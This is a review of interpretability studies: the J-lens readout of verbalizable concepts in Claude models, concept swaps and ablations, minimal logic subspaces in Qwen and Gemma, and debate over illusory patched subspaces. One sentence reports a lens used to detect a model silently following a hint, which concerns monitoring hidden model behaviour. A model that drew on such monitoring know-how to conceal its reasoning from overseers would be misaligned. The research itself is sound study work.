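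Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come from counting effects on later words. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes this point in one of the outside reviews that Anthropic commissioned and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Versions of the J-lens that count only the effect at the same position do only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests. This is expected if models prepare for later tokens, as in the pre-caching experiments, because a concept stored for later use may have little effect on the next word.

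### The J-space and the coordinate swap

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can reproduce any hidden state exactly. To make "the verbalizable part" of a hidden state mean something, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few J-lens vectors at a time, with weights that cannot be negative:

$$h_\ell\approx\sum_{w\in S}c_w v_w,\qquad c_w\ge 0,\quad |S|\le k$$

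A search procedure called gradient pursuit chooses the set $S$ and the weights $c_w$ to bring the sum as close as it can to $h_\ell$. The limit $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such short sums can produce. The sum found for a hidden state is its J-space component, and the rest of the hidden state is the remainder. Since $S$ can be different at every token, the J-space is a collection of many small cones, one for each possible choice of words, rather than a subspace.

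To test whether the model uses a word in the J-space, they exchange it for another. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ the edit is

$$V=[v_a\;\;v_b],\qquad c=V^{+}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which reads off how much of each J-lens vector the hidden state contains while allowing for their overlap, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. Whatever lies at right angles to both vectors stays as it was.

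The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the concept of a spider, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. At intermediate layers, the J-lens lists "spider". Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the spider and ant vectors in the hidden state at every position, then let the rest of the network run. For example, if a hidden state contained 4 units of the spider vector and 1 unit of the ant vector, the swap would leave 1 unit of spider and 4 of ant. The swap does not change the representation of the request for a number of legs, except where that representation overlaps with those two vectors. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

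### Two-hop questions

They repeated the test on 50 such prompts, called two-hop because the model has to get from the clue to the concept and then to the answer. Each time, they chose a replacement concept at random from the same category. The model's first choice became the answer that fitted the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap could succeed without a second step if the spider vector already contained some of the direction for "8" and the ant vector some of the direction for "6". Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two edits worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the concept swap worked only by bringing in part of the answer, both edits should have worked at the same depth.

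Nanda considers a subtler version of this explanation. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might find a general "Frenchness" and a direction for capital cities in parallel, then combine them to get Paris without identifying France as a separate step. He thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely in the Claude models. But when he repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept on some prompts, so the parallel explanation remains open for those prompts.

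Nanda reports reproducing the core claims on the Qwen model, using Jacobians averaged over only 25 prompts. This replication matters more than usual because outsiders cannot inspect the Claude models' weights. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate variables in a shared space that the J-lens partly captures. He is less sure of the finer claims about the structure of that space, some of which may not hold in other models.

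A successful swap shows that the spider vector matters, but the model could also encode "spider" in other directions that matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without the J-lens. They averaged the hidden states over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split this direction, a simple kind of probe, into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance. They then swapped concepts along each part on 90 two-hop prompts.

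| What they swapped | Answer changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The J-space component of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder of the probes | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space clamped | 6% |

The last row shows the result of holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from the unedited run. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder mostly works by leading later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. However, this clamp also keeps the old concept in the J-space while keeping the new one out. A model with "France" in the remainder and "China" in the J-space has conflicting information, and it may simply follow the stronger signal. Replacing the J-space coordinates with an average over unrelated prompts would separate these possibilities. Either way, the J-space determines the answer when it conflicts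 with the remainder, even though it is the smaller part of the representation.

### Sums and planned rhymes

On an arithmetic problem, the J-lens shows the intermediate results in the order needed to solve it. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. The J-lens ranks 21 highest at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. To check this order without the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues edited the hidden state one layer at a time. To change a value, they added the difference between the average hidden state for the new value and the average for the old one. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around 71% of the depth, changing the 42 did so around 79%, and changing the 49 did so only near the end.

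The same sum in Sonnet 4.5 gives some of the best evidence that later layers operate on these values. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, as expected if the model still has to add 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead favoured 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the swap only made the model more likely to output "63", the two edits would have had the same effect. The J-space also contained "doubled", and changing it to "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

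In the first addition, by contrast, the 21 appeared already computed, and swapping the J-lens vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. The model seems to add these two numbers outside the J-space and store only the result in it. This fits Nanda's distinction between methods that find a model's variables and methods that find its algorithm. The J-lens finds variables, so it can show that the model represents 21 and that later layers use it, but not which heads and MLPs added 4 and 17.

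A variable can also be a word that the model will write several tokens later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continues with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already lists "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. Since "coming" changed to "morning" before the model reached the rhyme, the planned word was affecting the words leading up to it. Small transformers similarly stored sines for later positions, but here the stored item is itself a future output word.

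### Tasks that follow a swap and tasks that do not

In the tests so far, the model answered questions that required it to use a concept. Gurnee and colleagues next tested whether continuing ordinary text depends on the J-space in the same way. They used eight passages, each in a language that the text never names. In the question after a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at each token. When asked for the language, the model answered "French". Its answer for a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

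"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all the tasks, so the readout alone would have suggested that the model used it in all of them. The swap shows that the model used it in only some. The experiment's design may explain the difference. The edit covered the question but not the passage, whose hidden states still carried everything about Spanish, so attention heads could get the information needed to continue the text directly from the passage's tokens. The model could have used the same tokens to answer the question about the language, yet that answer changed, so the tasks do rely on different information. The experiment doesn't show that the two kinds of task use different heads or MLPs.

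Line wrapping gives a second contrast. To break lines correctly in text with a fixed line width, the model must keep track of how many characters a line contains. Across eleven passages, the J-space contained almost no number words when the model only had to continue the text. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

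The model evidently uses one form of the count to break lines and can produce another on demand. In the line-wrapping condition, the swap had almost nothing to exchange, so its failure to move the line break adds little evidence beyond the readout. But the readout itself shows that a model can compute a quantity and use it to choose the next token without putting the quantity's name in the J-space. Similarly, when the next word had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the J-space only when the question asked for the part of speech.

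Gurnee and colleagues call a task flexible if its answer changes to match a swap, and automatic if the swap has no effect. They suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass a concept to whichever later process the context calls for. In support, they swapped one country for another and asked about the country's capital, language or continent. The same edit should change all of these answers, and it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries. It worked less often with months, rarely with animals, and never in 48 trials with number words. Across all four categories it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit.

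Success was greater when the original concept was strongly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words do not match. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict whether a new task will use the J-space, and they propose that a task could be defined as "automatic" if it does not depend on the J-space. Under that definition, it would be circular to cite the J-space as evidence that automatic and flexible tasks differ.

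### Removing the strongest J-space directions

To test how much of a model's ability depends on the J-space overall, which swapping one concept at a time cannot show, Gurnee and colleagues removed its strongest contents. At each position, in every layer of a chosen band, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the hidden state's projection onto each. They exempted the vectors for the unaltered model's ten most likely next tokens, because deleting a word the model was about to write would damage the answer directly. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation cover different ranges of layers.

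Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions almost to zero. On documents like those used in pretraining, the model's predictions changed much less at most positions. Where they did change, the model stayed fluent but lost track of something it had inferred from the context, such as the subject of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. So the J-space also helps the model predict ordinary text, though apparently not most words.

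The sparing rule affects this comparison because it deliberately protects the ten most likely next tokens, which a model needs to continue a text. Without the rule, ordinary prediction would presumably suffer far more. But the rule also protects the final answer to a two-hop question, so it cannot by itself explain why performance on those questions fell more. The ablation can still remove concepts that the model needs but won't say next, which the experiment was meant to target. The result supports a distinction between the concepts a model holds and the word it is about to produce, but it is weaker evidence for a distinction between reasoning and text continuation as wholes.

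The results on fourteen tasks don't divide cleanly between language and reasoning either. Even heavy ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment or judging whether a sentence is acceptable. But it pushed Sonnet 4.5 well below the unaltered Haiku 4.5 on two-hop questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, TriviaQA, summaries, translation and sonnets. Ablation therefore impaired translation and sonnet writing, which are clearly language production, but hardly affected picking the odd one out, which requires some comparison of meanings.

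Answer format separates the two groups of tasks at least as well. In the unaffected tasks, the model chooses from a few labels or copies something from the prompt, while the damaged tasks require it to produce words that are not in the prompt. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but only MMLU questions include answer options. Asking the same questions with and without options would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

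The unaffected tasks may also depend on the J-space more than the scores suggest. Nanda warns that averaged Jacobians give noisy directions, so deleting a J-lens vector removes only a fraction of the concept. The model could still do a task because enough of the concept remains.

The remaining two tasks used the GSM8K problems. The ablation hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a written solution contains the intermediate results, so the model can read them from the text instead of holding them in the J-space. The sparing rule probably helps too. Just after "2 * 3 =", the intermediate result 6 is also the most likely next token, so the ablation leaves its direction alone. When the model has to give the final answer immediately, an intermediate result is often not among the most likely next tokens,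 so the ablation can remove it.

### The layers and directions involved

Gurnee and colleagues place the useful J-space between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. In earlier layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Within this range, the same words tend to persist from one token to the next, as a topic or a partial result would. In the last few layers, the readouts become predictions of the next token.

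The start of the band could be an artefact, because the averaged Jacobian may fail to read early layers that are far from the output. One test that doesn't use the J-lens replaced the input embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed near one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. Some aspect of how the model processes concepts therefore changes at that depth, but the test does not rule out verbalizable content in the early layers.

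The band covers more than half of the network. If Llama and Qwen2.5 have a similar band, it would include both the layers critical for mathematics just past Llama's midpoint and the one more than four fifths of the way through Qwen2.5. The band's location therefore doesn't show whether reasoning depends on middle or late layers. Within the band, earlier and later layers had different effects in an experiment on naming and avoiding a concept. The model read a sentence that implied a country, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. Deleting the J-lens vector for the implied country in late layers, 75% to 92% of the way through the network, made the model less likely to name it in both cases. Deleting it in earlier layers, from 38% to 54%, hardly affected the model's ability to name the country when asked to, but made it about five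 times as likely to name the country when it was supposed to avoid it. The vector for "France" seems to help the model keep track of the concept at the earlier depths and say the word at the later ones.

Even inside the band, the J-space accounts for little of the variation in the hidden states, never more than 10% above what the same number of random directions would explain. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, but they represent fewer separate ideas because many are near-synonyms or members of one category. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared anywhere in the band at one time, and only one or two in a single layer.

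The J-space's vectors together span most of the residual stream, and which few of them matter changes from token to token. So although the J-space accounts for a small share of the variance, it is not a small part of the network that one could cut out. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache contrast this with the brain in their part of the *External commentary*. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units that carry everything else. Measurements of the network's weights also show that MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, so many components respond to these vectors but are not reserved for them.

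Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of attention heads in the band that most strongly and faithfully copy J-lens vectors between positions. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words remained in the J-lens readout, compared with 86% after they disabled random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, against 2% for the random heads. The selected heads matter more for what the J-space contains than for the immediate output. In a separate task, the model had to report a concept that the experimenters had injected into the prompt's hidden states. Disabling the selected heads reduced its success rate from 54% to 9%. Gurnee and colleagues did not report the effect on two-hop questions, which would have tied the heads more directly to inference.

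### Words for later and words in general

A copying task gives the clearest evidence of computation separate from next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a crookedly hung painting. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successive depths. In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word the model was writing. The model did not write either number. A vector can therefore hold the result of a calculation while the output at that position serves a different task.

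The separation from language in general is much weaker, because the J-lens looks for directions that change which words the model writes now or later. It cannot find a reasoning step that has no words associated with it. Some of the results also follow partly from this definition. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They then tried to replace its choice with another by editing either the J-space component of the concept's representation or the remainder, at equal strength. The replacement was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials when they edited the J-space component and 5% when they edited the remainder. Directions selected for their effect on words should be better at changing which word the model says. The two-hop results are more surprising, because the edited word was not the answer.

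Because the J-lens is restricted to single tokens, it misses words that span several tokens as well as wordless reasoning. For "photosynthesis", it finds only the fragment "phot". To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each whole word from passages that lead up to it. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with these directions changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, whereas swapping the first fragments of their names did not. The boundary of the J-space therefore depends partly on how the vocabulary divides words, and its contents also vary with the vocabulary. The Qwen model's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda found tokens meaning "what does this mean" when the model processed ambiguous sentences. Preliminary tests suggest that these tokens help the model interpret such sentences, so they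 seem to reflect a procedure more than a stored fact.

A readout may also provide little information beyond the text itself. In a pre-registered test, one researcher used the public lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.75 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.69, but the difference was smaller than the margin set in advance. The test was informal, covered one behaviour, and did not examine the causal role of the directions.

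The J-space may hold whatever information the model has to carry across intervening text, whether or not the task requires an inference. Dehaene and Naccache describe a preliminary experiment in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For instance, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last, with a variable number of distracting words between them. Removing the J-space impaired prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Both cases are next-token predictions based on the same kind of association, and neither needs an unstated intermediate concept. If the result holds up, part of the apparent difference between reasoning and text continuation may be a difference between using distant and nearby information.

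## Keeping or removing a low-dimensional logic subspace

The J-space is hard to remove because its active directions change from token to token. A fixed subspace would be easier to test. Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for one that supports logic and little else, by analogy with the brain network for formal reasoning. To test what probing studies leave open, they removed directions tied to logical validity and measured how this affected the model's performance on logic problems, other tasks and ordinary text.

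### The search for a minimal viable subspace

Their method finds what they call a minimal viable subspace (MVS), the smallest set of directions at one layer that preserves a task when everything else at that layer is gone. Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector at the layer, $\mu$ the average vector over unrelated text, and $U$ a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. Retention keeps only what varies within the subspace, and ablation keeps everything else:

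$$h_{\text{keep}}=\mu+UU^\top(h-\mu),\qquad h_{\text{remove}}=\mu+(I-UU^\top)(h-\mu)$$

Suppose the stream has three coordinates, the average $\mu$ is (1, 0, 1), and $U$ is the direction (1, 0, 0). The vector (2, −1, 3) differs from the average by (1, −1, 2). Retention keeps only the first difference and gives (2, 0, 1). Ablation keeps only the other two and gives (1, −1, 3). In the experiments, each edit applies at every token position, and the later layers then run normally.

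To find $U$, Kean and Boix-Adsera freeze the model and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(U)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_U(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $p$ is the intact model's distribution over the next token at the end of prompt $x$, and $p_U$ is the distribution under retention. They repeat the search for a range of ranks at 15 depths in each model. The loss compares the model only with itself and uses no correct answers. However, the intact models judge nearly all the syllogisms correctly, so their outputs serve almost as well as labels.

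The smallest rank found is an upper bound on the rank needed, since the search can miss a smaller subspace that works. The search failed at first in Qwen3-8B, where a single coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onward. Between layers 6 and 14, the loss stalled near $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), the loss of a model that gives two answers equal probability. When Kean and Boix-Adsera forced two dominant coordinates into the subspace, the loss at layer 6 fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034.

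The ablation experiment reuses the subspace found by retention, without further training. This makes the ablation results more convincing, because the subspace was not selected for how much its removal would hurt logic.

### Syllogisms against other tasks

Each logic problem has a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model outputs whether the conclusion follows. The problems use four forms of argument, shown here for the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink".

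| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | The desk is pink | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | The desk is not pink | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | The desk is cool | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | The desk is not cool | Yes |

Each form also has a version with a negated rule ("then it is not pink"), so that the answer cannot be inferred from negation in the rule alone. Kean and Boix-Adsera combined the resulting eight forms with 14 phrasings of the rule, 48 sets of content and two vocabularies, one of real words and one of nonwords. Removing 32 items in which a noun and a verb shared a stem left 10,720. They trained the subspaces on real words and tested them on three sets of 256 items: one with new content, one with nonwords, and one with phrasings absent from training, such as "The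 set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts".

The clearest results come from layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, with a subspace of rank 2, and layer 21 of the 48-layer Gemma-4-12B, with a subspace of rank 1. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on the three sets was 0.97 to 0.99 before any intervention. It was still 0.96 to 0.99 when the model kept only the subspace, and 0.50 to 0.51, or chance, when it lost the subspace. Ablation hardly affected factual questions, recalling words from a list, naming the ink colour of a colour word, or multiplication. Retention pushed these tasks down to chance or below. (A score can fall below chance because any reply other than a permitted label counts as wrong.)

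Similarly, removing the subspace barely changed next-token predictions on ordinary text, while keeping only the subspace changed them greatly. But the test used a single short passage about an English actor, and predicting such text rarely requires judging whether a conclusion follows. If the validity directions also help a model continue an argument, the effect would appear in text such as a legal judgment or a mathematics textbook, though an average over all tokens could still hide it. Removing the J-space changed predictions at only a minority of positions, some of which depended on an earlier inference.

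The arithmetic control is also easier than it sounds, because it uses one-digit products such as 4 × 9, which a model can recall without calculating. Kean and Boix-Adsera excluded two-digit products because the intact Qwen model got only half of them right. A pattern-completion test was also uninformative for Qwen, since the intact model's accuracy was 0.54 with two options, close to chance. The controls therefore separate the syllogisms from memory and attention tasks much better than from other kinds of reasoning.

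Retention and ablation together look like a double dissociation, but the two parts differ greatly in size (2 and 4,094 dimensions in Qwen), so the failure of the controls under retention is weak evidence about logic. The survival of logic under retention and its loss when so little is removed are stronger evidence. A fairer comparison would find a rank-2 subspace for word recall in the same way and check that removing it spares logic. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose finding subspaces for other tasks as future work. They report no comparison with random or otherwise matched subspaces of the same rank.

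### A verdict or an inference

A more basic objection is that the one or two directions may contain only the model's answer and none of the machinery that produced it. The model has to choose between two answers, so a single number can encode its choice, say positive for valid and negative for invalid. If the layers before the intervention have already computed the answer, keeping the subspace will preserve it and removing the subspace will delete it, which would produce the reported results. This objection is based on the experiment's design and does not come from Kean and Boix-Adsera, who describe their results as evidence of specialised machinery for logic.

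The paper's own linear probes fit the objection quite well. They test for validity, which part of the rule the fact concerns, and whether the fact affirms or denies that part. The probes improve across the middle layers and become nearly perfect by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma, close to the layers where ablation was selective.

Some layer has to combine the first two pieces of information to get the third. Let $a$ be 1 if the fact concerns the "if" part of the rule and 0 if it concerns the "then" part. Let $s$ be 1 if the fact affirms that part and 0 if it denies it. The argument is valid exactly when $a=s$. No weighted sum of $a$ and $s$ can separate the valid cases, (1, 1) and (0, 0), from the invalid ones, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the model needs a nonlinear step. If the subspace contained only $a$ and $s$, it would hold the inputs to the inference, and later layers would still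 have to perform the nonlinear step.

Kean and Boix-Adsera plot the activations within rank-2 subspaces. In Qwen, a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments, so the nonlinear step has already happened by layer 22. In Gemma, the points instead cluster by form of argument, and later layers may still have to determine validity from the form. Later layers could also, in principle, combine numbers from several tokens, because retention preserves one or two numbers at every token of the prompt. Applying retention to all tokens but the last in one run, and to the last token alone in another, would show which tokens carry the needed information.

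Even under the verdict reading, the results show something useful about depth. After ablation at layer 22, nearly everything about the premises remains in the residual stream, yet the later layers do not work out the verdict again, so the inference apparently happens once, earlier in the network. The smallest sufficient rank also falls sharply with depth, as one would expect if the model gradually reduces the content of the premises to a yes or no. MVS does not identify the heads and MLPs that do this, but the layers where the rank falls are the natural place to look for them.

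Models seem to represent other kinds of judgment in few dimensions too. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies how models represent whether an answer is correct, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In five models, at the layer tested, at most five dimensions carried the causal effect. The paper also notes that erasing a direction can show that a model needs it, but not that the mechanism has few dimensions. A mechanism with many dimensions can also fail when one is removed. Evidence that the logic subspace is low-dimensional therefore has to come from tests that keep only that subspace, rather than tests that remove it.

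### The answer "1" and deductions of several steps

In the logic task, 1 always means valid and 2 always means invalid, so a subspace that holds "about to write 1" would preserve performance as well as one that holds "valid". Kean and Boix-Adsera checked for this by asking the same two-option questions from the MMLU knowledge test with 1 and 2 as labels and then with A and B. Without intervention, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the two sets of labels.

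At the last layer Kean and Boix-Adsera tested in Qwen, ablating the logic subspace cut accuracy on the 1/2 version to 0% but didn't reduce it on the A/B version. The subspace at that layer controls the digits themselves. Guessing between two labels would give about 50% accuracy, so 0% suggests that the model stopped writing valid labels altogether. The contrast was weaker in Gemma, which lost some accuracy on every format. They speculate that Gemma's output channel may be more abstract.

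At layer 22 in Qwen, ablation did not damage MMLU, so the model does not need that subspace for every 1/2 answer. The subspace may still be tied to the digit on the syllogism task, because the model may not have turned its MMLU answer into a digit by that depth. Swapping the syllogism labels, so that 1 means invalid, would test this more directly. The subspace would hold validity if valid arguments stayed on the same side of the line in the plot, or the planned digit if they switched sides.

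Keeping only the rank-2 logic subspace also becomes less selective in later layers. With only that subspace, Qwen first recovers the ability to tell sentences from strings of nonwords at layer 26, and word recall at layer 30. Once the model has settled on an answer, a two-dimensional subspace that holds the next digit would preserve any task answered with that digit. In late layers, a search for a reasoning subspace can therefore find part of the mechanism that produces the output instead.

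Performance on one control task, PrOntoQA, drops under both interventions. Its prompts give statements about invented categories, such as "All snicks are cumps. All blints are snicks. Hannah is a blint", and ask whether Hannah is a snick. Answering takes up to three steps. Kean and Boix-Adsera had to rebuild the task because, on their first version, a program that answered "true" whenever the queried word appeared in the premises got all 800 items right. On the rebuilt version, the intact Qwen model scores 0.736 and the intact Gemma model scores 0.989.

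The two effects probably have different causes. Ablation may hurt because PrOntoQA, like the syllogisms, requires judging whether something follows from the premises, and the model may represent that judgment in a shared direction. If so, the subspace is more general than the syllogism templates. Retention may hurt because the model has not finished a longer deduction by the layer of the intervention. It still needs the information that Hannah is a blint and that blints are snicks, and one or two numbers per token can hold little of it. If so, retention at a somewhat later layer should hurt performance on PrOntoQA less. If the subspace contained general mechanisms for deduction, retaining it should have supported both tasks.

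The MMLU average covers 59 sets of questions, three of which test formal logic, logical fallacies and reading arguments. If accuracy on those three fell by 30 points, the average would drop by only about 1.5 points, so a stable average does not show that the model could still answer those questions.

### Subspaces for formats, relations and concepts

Other researchers report similarly described low-dimensional subspaces, but they find them using different methods, and the subspaces carry different information. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) look for a subspace that represents the same reasoning regardless of notation. They wrote three examples each of 18 "reasoning concepts", including modus ponens, greatest common divisors and mental rotation, and expressed every example in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. They ran the resulting 324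 texts through five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

To extract the subspace at a layer, the researchers averaged each concept's final-token vectors over all its versions. They then used principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which the 18 averages varied most. Using only these directions, a classifier trained on one notation could identify the concept in another with 53–72% accuracy, against 5.6% by chance. So the models represent something that the notations share.

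It is less clear that the subspace captures reasoning. The texts already contain their conclusions, and the models only read them. A direction that distinguishes modus ponens from mental rotation could also represent the topic of the text. In the printed example, the Python function is even called "modus_ponens".

The causal test is weaker than it first appears. Yuan and Su replaced the ten components with those from the same problem in another notation and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. The overlap was 90–96%, compared with 44–56% when they replaced the whole vector. They conclude that the subspace is causally sufficient for reasoning across formats. But replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%, because a small edit that does nothing also leaves the output alone. High overlap shows that the edit was compatible with the rest of the computation.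 Sufficiency would require removing the other directions, as Kean and Boix-Adsera do. (For all five models, the reported overlap also lies above its own 95% confidence interval, so the exact figures are unreliable.)

Removing the ten directions changed the predictions, with a divergence between 0.05 and 0.43. Removing five directions that distinguish the notations changed the predictions 1.6 to 21 times as much, depending on the model. One would expect this if the next token depends more on whether the text is Python or French than on the concept it illustrates. Yuan and Su did not measure whether the models could still solve problems after the removal.

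Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a better causal test in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. Their prompts gave several examples of a relation, which the model had to apply to a new case. They corrupted the examples so that they no longer shared a relation, which lowered accuracy, and then restored part of the vector from the clean prompt. In Llama-3-8B, restoring 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and restoring all the others recovered none. Inserting the components for a different relation redirected the answers to that relation. Subspaces of the same rank had little effect when they were random or taken from other tasks.

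The logic study lacks that last comparison. Even so, the subspace that Tang and colleagues find appears to specify which relation the model should apply, while the model could apply that relation to the new case outside it. They say that their results do not imply a low-dimensional circuit.

The number of dimensions seems to depend on how many things the model has to tell apart. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give Llama-3.1 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and have it name the object. With 24 examples in the prompt, it names 88% correctly. They find a subspace whose internal structure persists from the middle layers to the late ones, and report from ablation and isolation tests that it plays a causal role. But the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation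 in hidden states rises sharply in the middle layers, whereas the rank of the logic subspace falls. These are different measures, since hidden states may vary a great deal along a direction that doesn't matter to the task. The tasks also differ, because a verdict has two possible values and Xu and colleagues use 1,854 objects. A rank of 1 or 2 may therefore reflect the simplicity of the answer more than the simplicity of logic. Applying MVS to syllogisms for which the model has to supply the conclusion would help to settle this.

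### An illusion in patching subspaces

Even a subspace with strong causal effects may not be the one that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden vector is $(x,0,x)$, and the output is

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The first hidden unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes information from the input to the output.

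Take the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the first two units and ignores the third. Suppose the network is processing $x=1$, and an experimenter patches in the component along $v$ from a run with $x=5$. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for $x=5$. The patch succeeds even though neither unit contributes to the output in normal operation. The difference in the first unit between the two runs moves the second unit away from zero, which activates a path to the output that is usually inactive.

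Retention and ablation do not rule this out. Suppose $x=4$ and the reference average is zero. The hidden vector is (4, 0, 4). Keeping only the component along $v$ gives (2, 2, 0), and the output is still 4. Removing that component gives (2, −2, 4), and the output is 0. $v$ is therefore sufficient and necessary by the two tests that MVS uses.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the model should answer "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has a desired effect. Here the patch should make the model treat the two names as if they had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows the share of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

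| Patched location | Whole vector | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the learned direction's effect depends on a component that the MLP's output weights map to zero, and patching the whole MLP has no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They conclude that the direction is an artefact of the geometry, not a variable the model uses.

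The five originators of DAS and two co-authors dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that these directions are real facts about distributed representations. Their main example is the tiny network itself, where the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), plainly carries the signal. Removing the part of it that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that has only 20% of the original effect, so the third unit's direction would count as illusory too.

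The arithmetic depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. A proper patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1, and with $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$ the effect is 100%. But the misleading direction $v$ also passes the test once it is rescaled, because its remaining part points the same way. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply in a weaker form. Makelov and colleagues concede the related point that rotating the hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. Their argument relies on MLPs and attention heads being meaningful units in a real transformer.

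Wu, Geiger and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. The MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which risks overfitting. The first criticism has some merit, but several components often share a signal, and a component that shifts the odds by nearly half would matter if the effect were genuine.

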